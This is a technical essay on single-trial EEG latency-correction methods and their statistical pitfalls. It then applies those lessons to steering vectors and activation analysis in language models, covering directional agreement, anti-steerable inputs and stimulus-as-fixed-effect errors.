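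RIDE works best on large, late components. Ouyang and colleagues advise against using it to correct early ones because they vary little in timing and resemble alpha waves, which would make their estimated latencies nearly arbitrary. Users must also choose a time window for each component, usually after inspecting the average, and should check whether a different window would change the result.

### ERP images and independent components

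Experimenters can also look at the trials without realigning them. *Analysis and Visualization of Single-Trial Event-Related Potentials* (Jung, Makeig and colleagues, 2001) describes the ERP image, which draws each trial as a thin horizontal line coloured by voltage and stacks the lines in order of another measurement, such as reaction time. A component with a fixed delay from the stimulus forms a vertical band, while one that accompanies the button press follows the curve of the reaction times. One of the paper's images stacks 645 trials from a single person.

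Single trials are often too noisy to read in this form, so researchers may smooth the image with a moving average over 2 to 30 neighbouring trials. A window of 30 trials reduces independent noise by a factor of about 5.5, but it also hides differences between neighbours. The smoothed image can therefore show how the response changes with reaction time, but it can't reliably show what happened on a single trial.

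Jung and colleagues combined ERP images with independent component analysis (ICA), which relies on each source reaching different electrodes at different strengths. Suppose an electrode on the forehead records b + 0.2p, where b is a blink and p is a brain response, and an electrode further back records 0.1b + p. Subtracting a tenth of the first recording from the second leaves 0.98p and no blink. ICA estimates such weights from the recordings alone, by making the outputs as independent as possible. It assumes that each source has a fixed pattern across the scalp.

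They recorded from 31 electrodes in 28 healthy people and 22 people with autism or brain lesions, with 300 to 700 target trials for each person. ICA separated blinks, eye movements and muscle activity from brain responses. Some of these brain responses followed the stimulus, and others followed the button press. Researchers can set a blink component to zero and convert the rest back to electrode voltages, so they can keep trials they would otherwise discard. But ICA produces as many components as there are electrodes, and Ouyang and colleagues object that many are hard to classify and that there are no clear criteria for selecting them.

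### Regression with a term for shape

Woody's method allows the response to move but not to change shape. Regression can handle small changes in both. If y(t) is the average waveform and a trial contains a copy of it with size k and a small shift a, then

k·y(t + a) ≈ k·y(t) + k·a·y′(t)

where y′ is the slope of y. An ordinary regression of the trial on y and y′ estimates k and k·a, and dividing the second by the first gives the shift.

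Hu, Liang and colleagues (2011), in *Taking into account latency, amplitude, and morphology*, added a term for width. They made 441 copies of each participant's average wave by combining 21 shifts of up to 50 ms either way with 21 degrees of narrowing, down to half the original width. They then used principal component analysis to find three waveforms whose mixtures reproduce about 98% of the variation among the copies. These roughly represent the average wave, a shift and a change in width. They used regression to fit a mixture of the three to each trial, then read the peak's height and latency from the fitted curve.

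They tested the method on 12 volunteers who received painful laser pulses on the hand. The pulses evoke a negative wave, the N2, followed by a positive one, the P2. Single-trial peaks averaged 20.5 microvolts for the N2 and 15.5 for the P2, 33% and 46% higher than in the ordinary averages. The waves in the ordinary averages were also wider than the fitted single-trial waves, by 28% for the N2 and 45% for the P2. Jitter preserves area, so smearing would lower and widen an averaged wave by the same factor, which roughly matches these figures. This match isn't independent evidence, because the heights and widths come from the same fitted curves and the 441 copies included narrowed waves but no widened ones.

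In simulations, the extra term improved the estimates mainly when noise was low. At high noise, the added flexibility led the regression to fit some of the noise. Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by filtering the trials first.

### Testing the estimates

Simulations let researchers compare estimated latencies with true ones. In *Simulation Studies of Latency Measures of Components of the Event‐Related Brain Potential*, accuracy rose steeply with the signal-to-noise ratio, and both Woody's filter and simple cross-correlation were more accurate than taking the highest point in each trial. In *An evaluation of methods for single-trial estimation of P3 latency*, Jaškowski and Verleger (2000) also found that every method they tested depended critically on this ratio, and that more sophisticated methods had some advantage at realistic noise levels.

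For real recordings, the true latencies are unknown, so researchers often use reaction times as a rough check. Ouyang, Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed eight algorithms and tested them on simulated and real data in *Exploiting the intra-subject latency variability from single-trial event-related potentials* (2017). They compared how closely each algorithm's estimates of variability in the brain response related to variability in reaction times. They explain that single-trial estimation is difficult because signal and noise overlap in frequency, so filtering can't fully separate them.

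Depuydt and colleagues provide a similar comparison of ten methods. For the simulations, they added half a cycle of a sine wave, at a known time, to real trials with frequent sounds. They then applied the methods to the real responses to rare sounds and correlated the estimated P300 latencies with reaction times. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.30:

| Method | Correlation with reaction time |
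|---|---|
| Convolutional LSTM neural network | 0.30 |
| EEGNet, a small neural network for EEG | 0.29 |
| Repeated template matching, as in Woody's method | 0.26 |
| Template matching without repetition | 0.20 |
| ICA, several components | 0.17 |
| ICA, one component | 0.10 |
| Dynamic time warping, which stretches trials to fit a template | 0.08 |

Even at the highest correlation, the estimated latencies share only 9% of their variance with reaction times. Some of the rest is estimation error, but we don't know how much. Reaction time also includes the preparation of the movement, so even a perfect estimate of P300 latency would not predict it exactly.

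ICA with one component was among the best methods on the simulated data and among the worst on the real data. The simulations added an independent wave with a fixed scalp pattern to background EEG. Depuydt and colleagues suggest that this creates the kind of source ICA can isolate, while real responses are more complex. The simulations also favored the neural networks, which had been trained on data generated the same way. The networks did best on the real recordings too, but only by a small margin over Woody's method.

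### Peaks made from noise

A method that searches each trial for the best match will always find one, even when there was no response. Suppose the trials contain only noise, with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts after filtering, and the search window has ten time points at which the noise is effectively independent. An ordinary average of 100 trials would have noise of 1 microvolt. But if an experimenter aligns every trial to its highest point, the value there is the largest of ten random draws, which is about 1.54 standard deviations on average, so the realigned average peaks at about 15.4 microvolts. Adding trials makes the peak smoother but does not lower it, because every new trial contributes its own highest point.

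Template matching has the same problem. It selects the moment when the noise most resembles the template, so the average of the aligned noise resembles it too. Using a template from other trials or other people does not prevent this, because each trial's own noise still determines its shift. In Woody's method, the false peak also becomes part of the next template.

Depuydt and colleagues found that Woody's method distorted the realigned waveform in simulations, where they knew the correct shape. Similar peaks appeared when they used the method on real P300 recordings, and they think errors in the latencies may have caused them.

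Alignment can also make an occasional response look like one that occurs on every trial. Suppose the brain produces a response of 20 microvolts on half the trials and none on the rest, with the same noise and search window as before. When the trials are aligned to their highest points, those with a response average about 22 microvolts at the peak and those without one average about 15. The overall peak is about 19 microvolts, which could be mistaken for a 20 microvolt response on every trial. Deciding whether some trials contain no response requires a separate test for distinct response states.

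Groups with different amounts of noise can produce false peaks of different heights. Depuydt and colleagues studied the N400 effect, the difference between the brain's responses to sentences with and without errors of meaning, in 110 people. Ordinary averages showed a larger effect in young adults than in people aged 60 or over. After realignment with the neural networks, the effect was also larger in young adults than in middle-aged ones. The estimated latencies varied more in young adults, which would shrink the effect in their ordinary average, so Depuydt and colleagues concluded that jitter did not cause the decline with age.

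This is a reasonable argument for the gap between young and old, which was already visible without realignment. The gap between young and middle-aged people is less certain, because noisier recordings from the young adults would produce more variable latency estimates and could also raise their realigned average.

An ERP image sorted by latencies estimated from the EEG can show a neat diagonal band even if every trial is noise. Sorting by reaction time avoids this problem because the order of the trials doesn't depend on the EEG.

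### A classifier for repeated faces

Latency correction can also change how well a classifier distinguishes between conditions. Li, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the influence of latency variability on EEG classifiers*, used recordings from 194 people who had learned a set of faces. Before each target face, they saw either the same face (the primed condition) or an unfamiliar one (the unprimed condition). EEGNet had to predict the condition from one second of EEG on a single trial. Li and colleagues retrained it after each stage of correction:

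| Data given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original trials | 75% |
| C part only, extracted with RIDE | 71% |
| Jitter within each condition removed | 77% |
| Timing difference between conditions removed | 69% |

They concluded that jitter within a condition makes classification harder, while the difference in timing between conditions makes it easier. The first conclusion is less secure. They ran RIDE separately for each person and condition, and describe no step that keeps the test trials out of the templates. RIDE therefore aligned each trial to a template from its own condition, primed or unprimed. Even if the trials contained only noise, this could make the two conditions look different, because the noise in each would come to resemble its template. This may explain part of the gain from 71% to 77%. The correction also requires knowing each trial's condition, which a classifier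 would have to predict on new data.

The drop from 77% to 69% is better evidence, because both figures come from trials aligned in this way. The drop also fits a change in the averages. Before Li and colleagues removed the timing difference, the difference between primed and unprimed trials had one polarity at 340–460 ms and the opposite polarity at 580–700 ms. Afterward, this reversal disappeared. A single wave that arrives earlier in one condition produces such a reversal, because subtracting the later copy from the earlier one gives a positive difference followed by a negative one. The reversal therefore needn't reflect two separate processes. The corrected averages still differed, with a larger and broader wave for unprimed faces.

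### Controls and other safeguards

The most direct check for a false peak is to run the same method on EEG recorded without a stimulus. Hu and colleagues applied their regression to resting EEG from 3.5 to 5 seconds after each laser pulse. The estimated peak heights averaged −0.7 microvolts for the N2 and 0.4 microvolts for the P2. Neither average differed significantly from zero, and Hu and colleagues concluded that the method was unbiased.

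That conclusion is too broad. Their regression can fit a wave upside down, so positive and negative fits to noise cancel in the average even if each is too large. The spread of these estimates is more informative. Their standard deviations were 10.8 microvolts for the N2 and 8.3 for the P2, about half the estimated size of the real responses. A single estimate of 10 microvolts could easily be noise, although an average over many estimates would be more reliable.

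Ouyang and colleagues tested RIDE in two other ways. They mixed each participant's trials from both conditions, split them at random into two sets, and compared the reconstructed ERPs, with 100,000 random splits in all. They also ran RIDE on 100,000 simulated datasets that contained only noise. In both tests, significant differences between the two sets appeared no more often than expected by chance. This is good evidence that RIDE doesn't create differences between identical conditions. But neither test rules out false peaks, because if RIDE produced the same false peak in both sets, subtracting one from the other would remove it.

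Another precaution is to discard trials with no convincing response. Smulders, Kenemans and Kok (1994), in *A Comparison of Different Methods for Estimating Single-trial P300 Latencies*, tried rejecting a trial if its best match in the expected P300 period was no better than its best match in a later one. This removed many more trials and altered the apparent effects of the task and of age, because the remaining trials were not a random sample. Jaškowski and Verleger likewise warn that selecting good trials can introduce bias.

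In *Exploring a Dynamic Template Matching Algorithm*, Lesche, Sadus and colleagues (2025) match a template to each person's averaged EEG signal and report how well it fits, so that researchers can inspect poor matches by hand or discard them. The resulting latencies agreed closely with those chosen by experts (intraclass correlation 0.89). But the method works on averages, which contain much less noise than single trials.

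Researchers can also check a measure's consistency by computing it separately from odd and even trials and correlating the results across participants. *Variability of Single Trial ERP Measures Within a Session is Systematic* reports split-half correlations of 0.70 and above for peaks measured on single trials in 70 adults. Such correlations show that a measure distinguishes consistently between people, but not that it measures the response. If some people's recordings are always noisier, a method that turns noise into peaks would give them larger peaks in both halves.

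A relationship with behaviour is harder to explain by noise alone. In the laser experiment, participants rated their pain after each pulse, and the ratings correlated with the single-trial heights at 0.38 for the N2 and 0.25 for the P2. Despite their large errors, these estimates must contain some information about individual trials. But the behavioural measure has to be independent of the method. If researchers use reaction times as the starting point for finding the P300, as in the semantic priming study, a correlation between its latency and reaction time is much weaker evidence that they have found it.

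## Which EEG lessons apply to language models

Single-trial methods exist because an EEG recording mixes a small response with a large amount of unrelated brain activity. A language model has no such background activity, because when its weights are frozen, the same input produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

### Where the variation comes from

A brain is never in exactly the same state twice. According to *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, large differences in brain activity before a visual stimulus can switch the response to an entirely different course, which corresponds to unconscious processing. A frozen language model starts every input with the same weights and no activity left over from the previous input. Its closest equivalent to a prior state is the earlier text in the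 conversation, which the researcher can read and control.

When a model generates text, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The draw doesn't change the activations that led to it, and it affects later activations only because the chosen token becomes part of the input. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who sample only one answer per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt. Researchers can avoid this variation by reading the probability of an answer directly, as Panickssery and colleagues did for the corrigibility questions.

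Because a language model is deterministic, the noise term eᵢ in the steering equation, aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ = v* + eᵢ, is the same every time a researcher runs pair i. Averaging over many pairs still reduces the influence of eᵢ on v, but it does so by removing real differences in how the model responds to each pair.

### What is easier and what is harder in a model

A researcher can read every activation in a language model without sensor noise and can repeat an intervention exactly. Running the same input with and without a steering vector shows the vector's full effect on that input. EEG experimenters can't replay a trial with one thing changed, so they have to compare groups of trials. However, a model's activations mix information about the property being studied with information about the topic, the grammar and much else, so reading them exactly doesn't isolate that property.

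Language models are harder to analyse than EEG recordings because their activations have many more dimensions. The dataset of speech sounds used 20 electrodes, while GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers per token at each of 48 layers. In so many dimensions, the mean activation difference over a few pairs resembles each pair's difference even if the differences have nothing in common. Suppose ten activation differences have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Each still has a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their mean, because it is part of that mean. Its similarity to the mean of the other nine is zero. Comparing a difference with a mean that includes it is the same error as aligning EEG trials to noise, but here it is easy to avoid.

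Text also has no shared time axis. In EEG, 300 ms after the stimulus is the same point in every trial, but the twelfth token of one prompt has no particular relation to the twelfth token of another, and inputs differ in length. Researchers can align inputs at a landmark, such as the answer letter or the last token, but the positions in between still don't correspond.

### Clark's language-as-fixed-effect argument

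Because the variation comes from the inputs, differences between a model's activations are statistically more like differences between stimuli than between repeated trials. In psychology, Clark warned in 1973 against the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which is treating the particular words in an experiment as if they were the only words of interest. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, summarise the argument that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies, just as participants do, and that the analysis has to account for both. Otherwise, a result averaged over one set of items may not hold for new items.

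Suppose an experiment compares reaction times for ten nouns and ten verbs. Nouns and verbs don't differ in general, but individual words vary with a standard deviation of 30 ms. The choice of words alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of √(2 × 30²/10), or 13.4 ms. If the experiment has 100 participants, and variation between people and between single responses contributes a standard deviation of 6 ms, the total is √(13.4² + 6²), or 14.7 ms. An analysis that treats only the participants as a random sample would give an estimate of 6 ms. A difference of about 12 ms would then count as significant, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 42% of the time instead of 5%. Adding participants makes this worse, because it reduces the 6 ms but leaves the 13.4 ms unchanged.

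In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments and found that the false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. The problem is also common in brain imaging. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) reviewed 100 experiments and judged that 63 should have accounted for variation between stimuli. They knew of no primary study that had accounted for variation between stimuli and variation between participants together. They also reanalysed several datasets and found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50–200% in most of them.

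Clark proposed a test statistic that accounts for both kinds of variation. Researchers now more often use mixed-effects models, which estimate variation between participants and between items in one analysis. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the same approach to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems for language models.

An experiment on one frozen model has, in effect, one participant. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated outputs as independent participants inflates the sample size in research on language models. Suppose a researcher samples 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, and half of the variance lies between prompts. If the total variance is 1, the variance of the overall mean is 0.5/50 + 0.5/1,000 = 0.0105. The 1,000 answers therefore estimate the mean about as precisely as 95 independent answers would.

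The same calculation applies to contrast pairs. If 500 pairs come from five question templates, and each template affects the activation difference in its own way, adding more pairs from those templates won't remove the error from having only five templates. A brain-imaging study with eight films had a similar problem. When *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* treated the films as a sample from a larger population, a few brain regions showed consistent associations, but most effects were specific to particular films.

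Contrast pairs solve part of Clark's problem. In a reply summarised by Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that matching items across conditions greatly reduces the bias. A contrast pair matches a question with itself, so anything the question contributes equally to both sides cancels. But the size and direction of the effect can still vary between questions. Barr and colleagues show that an analysis that allows for differences in the overall level but not in the effect can produce very many false positives. In steering, the eᵢ are the differences in the effect, and an anti-steerable input is an extreme case.

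Differences between inputs can be larger than the effect a researcher wants to measure. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small language models and found that, in most configurations, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning shifted the answers more than assigning a persona did.

### A test for two response states

Clark's argument also affects tests of whether responses fall into distinct states. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021), Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues tested whether a barely audible sound produces a weak response on every trial, or a full response on some trials and none on others. Global neuronal workspace theory predicts the second pattern because it holds that information becomes conscious in an all-or-none event.

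Twenty people listened for a vowel in noise, which was absent on some trials and played at one of several levels on the others. For each person, a classifier learned to separate trials without a vowel from trials with the loudest one. Its output gave one number per trial in each 30 ms window. Sergent and colleagues then compared three models of these numbers:

- In the null model, the level of the vowel has no effect.
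- In the graded model, the numbers at each level form a single cluster, and the cluster's mean rises with the level.
- In the two-state model, each trial is in a low or a high state, and louder vowels make the high state more likely.

The graded and two-state models can predict the same averages, but they differ in the spread across trials. If the high state lies D above the low state and occurs with probability p, the variance is

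σ² + p(1 − p)D²

where σ² is the variance within each state. The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so the spread should peak for sounds near the threshold of hearing. With σ = 1 and D = 2, the standard deviation rises from 1 for inaudible sounds to 1.41 at the threshold, then falls back to 1 for clear ones.

Sergent and colleagues found such a peak from about 250 ms after the sound. The data favoured the graded model before then, and the two-state model for most of the period from 250 to 700 ms. The two-state model also predicted whether people reported hearing the vowel, with an AUROC above 0.75, although it was fitted without their reports. When the same people heard the sounds without having to report anything, the peak in the spread still appeared, but at somewhat louder levels.

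The statistical advantage of the two-state model is small. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (Van Rooyen, 2026) repeated the analysis on the same recordings and reproduced its main pattern over time. Between 435 and 495 ms, the two-state model predicted new trials better for 12 to 14 of the 20 people. Its average advantage made a set of about 180 trials only 1.5 to 1.7 times as probable. In the session without a task, the graded model ranked highest, although no time window passed the correction for multiple tests.

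Latency jitter could also look like two states, because a fixed time window catches the response on some trials and misses it on others. Van Rooyen therefore let the timing and size of the response vary from trial to trial in both models. The two-state model's estimated advantage hardly changed, so there was no sign that jitter had produced it. But the 95% interval included zero, and the new comparison had not passed all its checks on simulated data.

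### Why different thresholds can look like two states

Van Rooyen also adapted the test for a language model, Qwen3.6-27B. Each text has eight statements. Between zero and eight of them are clues to an unnamed concept, such as an animal, and the rest are about other concepts. A linear probe at one layer, trained to separate texts with eight clues from texts with none, gives each text a single score. The number of clues replaces the loudness of the vowel.

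In the workspace theory, the same stimulus can lead to either state because the brain fluctuates. A frozen model has no such fluctuations, so any variation at a given number of clues has to come from the choice of concept, clues and surrounding text.

Concepts can also need different numbers of clues. Suppose the probe's output for a concept with threshold k₀ follows the curve 1/(1 + e^(−3(k − k₀))), where k is the number of clues. At four clues, concepts with thresholds of 2 and 3 give outputs of 0.998 and 0.95, while those with thresholds of 5 and 6 give 0.05 and 0.002. The outputs form two clusters even though each concept's output rises continuously with the number of clues. The original graded model uses one threshold for all concepts, so a two-state model can fit these data better. With a gentler curve, such as one with 0.5 in place of 3, the same concepts give 0.73, 0.62, 0.38 and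 0.27, and the gap largely disappears.

Van Rooyen applies this caution to an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the middle layers, the model's internal representation switched abruptly from one country to the other. The switching point differed between pairs of countries, so a histogram pooled over prompts could show two clusters for the reason above. The caution doesn't apply to the sharpness of the switch within a single prompt, which is separate evidence.

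The human experiment may have the same weakness. It pooled two vowels and several noise recordings. People may hear the vowel more easily with some of these than with others, and none of the experiment's models accounted for that difference.

### The cross-entropy audit

The audit measures how often a test gives the wrong answer after researchers move it from brains to another system. It starts by fitting the competing models to part of the data and scoring their predictions on the rest. For n new trials, the score is

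Δ = (log q₂ − log q₁)/n

where q₂ is the probability density that the two-state model gives those trials and q₁ is the density from the graded model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat per trial. Changing the measurement unit, for instance from microvolts to volts, shifts both logarithms equally, so the difference stays the same. Scores from a brain and a model are therefore in the same unit, but van Rooyen warns that their sizes still aren't comparable, because the tasks and measurements differ.

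The researcher then states five choices behind the test: which models to compare, how to fit them, what counts as an independent sample, what the uncertainty interval describes, and how to reach a decision. The independent sample is a person in the human test and a concept in the language-model version. A result from the language-model version would generalise to new concepts in the same language model, but not to other language models.

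Finally, the researcher runs the whole test on simulated data for which the right answer is known. Van Rooyen simulated the probe's outputs for 64 concepts with 168 texts each, creating 1,000 datasets for each of 12 graded settings. With the original pair of models unchanged, the test wrongly found two states in 989 of these 12,000 datasets. Of these errors, 651 occurred when the simulated concepts had the widest spread of thresholds, and 338 when the concepts differed in how much their responses varied. None occurred in settings where the concepts were alike.

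The adapted procedure adds graded models in which concepts can differ in these ways, or in which the responses have a skewed distribution. It also adds more flexible two-state models, chooses the best model of each kind, and scores them on concepts that it has not used for fitting. Van Rooyen compared it with two standard statistical methods on the same simulations:

| Method | Two states found in 12,000 graded datasets | Two states found in 600 two-state datasets |
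|---|---|---|
| Adapted procedure | 0 | 599 |
| Dip test, which looks for more than one peak | 0 | 18 |
| Choice between one and two Gaussian curves | 5,577 | 412 |

These are good results, but the simulations favoured the adapted procedure. Every graded dataset came from a model that the procedure could fit, and none was close to the boundary between the two decisions. Real activations may follow some other pattern. The two-state datasets were also easy to detect, so the study doesn't show how weak a two-state effect must be before the procedure misses it.

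The procedure's 95% uncertainty interval was too narrow at six of the twelve graded settings. A 95% interval should contain its target about 95% of the time, and Van Rooyen required at least 90%. At those six settings, the interval contained the target 21.6% to 89.4% of the time. The target was estimated as the average result over repeated simulations. Correcting for how the procedure resamples concepts would raise two of the six above 90%. A replacement interval is in development.

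All of these error counts come from simulated data, and no confirmatory language-model data exist. Van Rooyen ran the procedure on real activations for 16 concepts at one layer, and it favoured the graded models. This was a trial run of the software, which van Rooyen does not treat as evidence about the model.

### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from EEG | Carries over? | In a language model |
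|---|---|---|
| An average can differ from every case behind it | Directly | A steering vector can point in a direction that none of its activation differences share. |
| Opposite responses cancel | Directly | Activation differences that point in opposite directions cancel, as rhythms in opposite phases do. |
| Aligning data to a template can create false agreement | Directly | Researchers should compare each pair with a mean that leaves it out. |
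| Methods need testing on data with a known answer | Directly | The simulated inputs should differ from one another as real ones do. |
| Noise falls with the square root of N | With changes | N counts independent inputs, and repeated runs of one input add nothing. |
| Latency jitter smears the average | With changes | The signal can appear at different tokens, and landmarks in the text have to replace the clock. |
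| Averages over a wide time window survive jitter | With changes | Averaging over all tokens dilutes a brief signal more in a longer text. |
| Single trials can reveal distinct response states | With changes | The states would be differences between inputs, so the analysis has to allow each item its own threshold. |
| Repeating a stimulus removes measurement noise | No | There is no sensor noise to remove. |
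| The brain's state before the stimulus changes the response | No | Earlier text can change the response, but it is a known part of the input. |
| A stimulus can reset an ongoing rhythm | No | A frozen model has no ongoing activity between inputs. |

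## When activation differences point in different directions

A steering vector works best when the activation differences averaged to make it point in nearly the same direction. If they point in several directions, steering may have a weak or reversed effect on some inputs.

### The mean as a compromise

Write dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ for the activation difference of pair i, and v for the mean of all N differences. For any other vector u, the average squared distance to the differences splits into two parts:

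(1/N) Σ |dᵢ − u|² = (1/N) Σ |dᵢ − v|² + |v − u|²

The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Only the last term depends on u, and it is zero when u = v, so the mean v is the single vector closest in squared error to all the differences. The remaining term equals the average squared length of the differences minus the squared length of v, whatever u is, and it is large when the differences vary widely.

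*First-Order Steering* (2026) uses least squares in this way to turn a fine-tuned change in a model's weights into steering vectors. The weight change shifts the activation by an amount that depends on the input. The method replaces that varying shift with the constant shift that has the smallest average squared error over a sample of activations.

Suppose every activation difference has length 1. For 70% of the inputs it is (1, 0), and for the other 30% it points 120 degrees away, at (−0.5, 0.87). The mean is (0.55, 0.26), which has a length of 0.61. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The mean has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the majority's difference and −0.08 with the minority's.

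The mean is at distance 0.52 from the majority's difference and 1.21 from the minority's. The zero vector is at distance 1 from both, so for the minority, which is 30% of the inputs, applying no steering is a better approximation than the best single vector.

Directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean, is 0.7 × 0.90 − 0.3 × 0.08, or 0.61. When all the differences have the same length, directional agreement is the length of the mean divided by that length. Here that length is 1, so the mean also has length 0.61. Disagreement therefore shortens the steering vector as well as changing its direction.

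### When steering goes backwards

The geometry of the differences doesn't by itself determine what steering does to the output. Let mᵢ(h) be a score for the behaviour on input i, as a function of the activation h at the steered layer. The gradient gᵢ lists how fast the score rises as each entry of h increases. For a small steering strength β, the effect on input i is approximately

β gᵢ·v

If this product is negative for a positive β, the input is anti-steerable.

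If each input's gradient equals its own activation difference, one unit of steering in the 70/30 example changes the score by 0.55 for the majority and −0.05 for the minority, for an average of 0.37. If the minority's activation differences pointed 150 degrees away from the majority's instead of 120, the effects would be 0.44 and −0.31, for an average of 0.22. Under this assumption, the average effect over the training pairs equals the squared length of v, so it can't be negative no matter how many inputs' scores fall.

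*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) describes the same weakness in a neural network that generates pairs of muons, a kind of subatomic particle. The paper builds its steering vectors from gradients, and notes that a difference of means optimises only the mean response, so the responses of individual pairs can be large but cancel out in the average.

In a language model, the gradient also depends on what the later layers do with the activation. An input can therefore be anti-steerable even if its activation difference matches the mean perfectly. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) makes the related point that an added direction has a stable effect only if the later layers turn it into a similar change in every context. That paper uses the approximation to motivate its choice of predictors and doesn't test it directly.

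The approximation also gets worse as β grows, because the gradient changes between h and h + βv. The exact effect is β times the average of gᵢ·v along the straight path between those points. A vector can therefore help on an input when β is small but hurt on the same input when β is large. In a study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) estimates effects by averaging gradients at several points on the path.

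### Two causes of low directional agreement

Activation differences can point in different directions even when they share a common component, because each also contains unrelated variation. Suppose every activation difference is v* + eᵢ, where v* has length 1 and the eᵢ have length 3 and are at right angles to v* and to one another. Each difference then has a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, with v*. Averaging 250 pairs shrinks the unrelated part from 3 to 3/√250 = 0.19, so the mean has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with v*. If the later layers respond to v* in the same way on every input, steering with the mean works equally well on all of them.

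Averaging is a good choice here. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that if all pairs differ by the same vector, the mean difference recovers it exactly. A common alternative, principal component analysis of the differences, finds the direction in which they vary most, which in this example would be part of the unrelated variation.

Agreement is just as low if the activation differences point in different directions for different inputs. Suppose there are ten equally common groups of inputs, each with its own activation difference of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Each difference again has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the mean. But the mean contains a tenth of each group's difference, so scaling it by ten would restore the full difference for a given input but also add the other nine at full strength.

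The spread of similarities between pairs of differences can distinguish these situations. Directional agreement can't, and neither can the average similarity, which is 0.1 in both. With a common direction, every pair has a similarity of 0.1. With ten groups, pairs from the same group have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Cluster-based steering methods search for this second pattern. Real activations probably combine both.

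### Stable means and individual inputs

A researcher might check a steering vector by computing it again from different pairs. If the two vectors match, there were enough pairs to estimate the average reliably. The match doesn't show that the vector resembles the individual differences, because the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs whether or not those differences point in similar directions.

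Suppose a researcher draws 250 pairs from the 70/30 population. The minority's share of the sample typically differs from 30% by about 3 percentage points, which rotates the mean by about 4 degrees. The sample mean then has a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with the population mean, yet 30% of the pairs still have activation differences roughly at right angles to both means.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured this stability in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions. For each dataset, Braun computed the mean of 500 activation differences, then compared it with the means of random subsets. In most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 for subsets of 100 differences and 0.95 for subsets of 150.

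The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which makes the similarity higher than it would be with fresh data. But the overlap can't explain most of the similarity. If the 500 differences had equal lengths and were all at right angles to each other, the average of 150 of them would have a similarity of only √(150/500), or 0.55, with the average of all 500.

The individual differences were much less alike. On average, they were about twice as long as the mean difference in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. Lengths varied fairly little within a dataset, so these ratios imply average cosine similarities to the mean difference of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively.

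Both results fit the square-root law. If each difference is four times as long as the mean, the part at right angles to the mean is √15, or about 3.9, times as long as the mean. Averaging 150 pairs reduces that part to 0.32 times the mean's length, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean of an unlimited supply of pairs. A dataset with very low directional agreement can therefore produce a steering vector that hardly changes from sample to sample.

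Braun also found that the lengths of the differences had a single peak in every dataset, and concluded that distributions with several peaks don't explain why some behaviours are hard to steer. Lengths alone can't support that conclusion, because differences of the same length can point in different directions. In the 70/30 example, every difference has a length of 1, although there are two separate groups.

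### Effects on individual inputs

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse how steering effects vary between inputs. They computed vectors for 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions that a language model wrote about a model's personality and attitudes. They tested each vector on held-out questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

Tan and colleagues scored each question by subtracting the logit of the unwanted answer from the logit of the wanted one. Logits are the numbers that a model turns into probabilities for the next token, and the difference between two of them is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means that the question is anti-steerable.

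For corrigibility, the slopes formed one cluster. They more often formed two in datasets with weaker effects, such as the myopic reward dataset, which tests whether the model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. In some datasets, one of the two clusters had negative slopes. Several datasets had almost as many anti-steerable inputs as steerable ones.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer labels, "A" and "B" or "Yes" and "No", across the training pairs. The vectors still worked better when the wanted answer had a particular label, which was "B" on one corrigibility dataset and "A" on a dataset about self-awareness. This differs from a model's ordinary preference for a letter, which affects its answers with and without steering and so drops out of the slope.

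The gradient argument may explain how such a bias remains after balancing. The score is the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of the other answer, and the wanted answer is "A" on half the questions and "B" on the other half. Suppose a vector raises the score by 1 through the behaviour itself, but also raises the logit of "A" relative to "B" by 1.5, because the letter contrast varied between pairs and didn't fully cancel. The score then rises by 2.5 where "A" is the wanted answer and falls by 0.5 where "B" is. The average effect is 1, the same as without the bias, but half the inputs are anti-steerable.

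A histogram of these effects would have two clusters even if the model represented the behaviour in the same way throughout. The labels explained a large share of the variance between inputs in some datasets, but most of the variance remained unexplained in others, so the format can't be the only cause.

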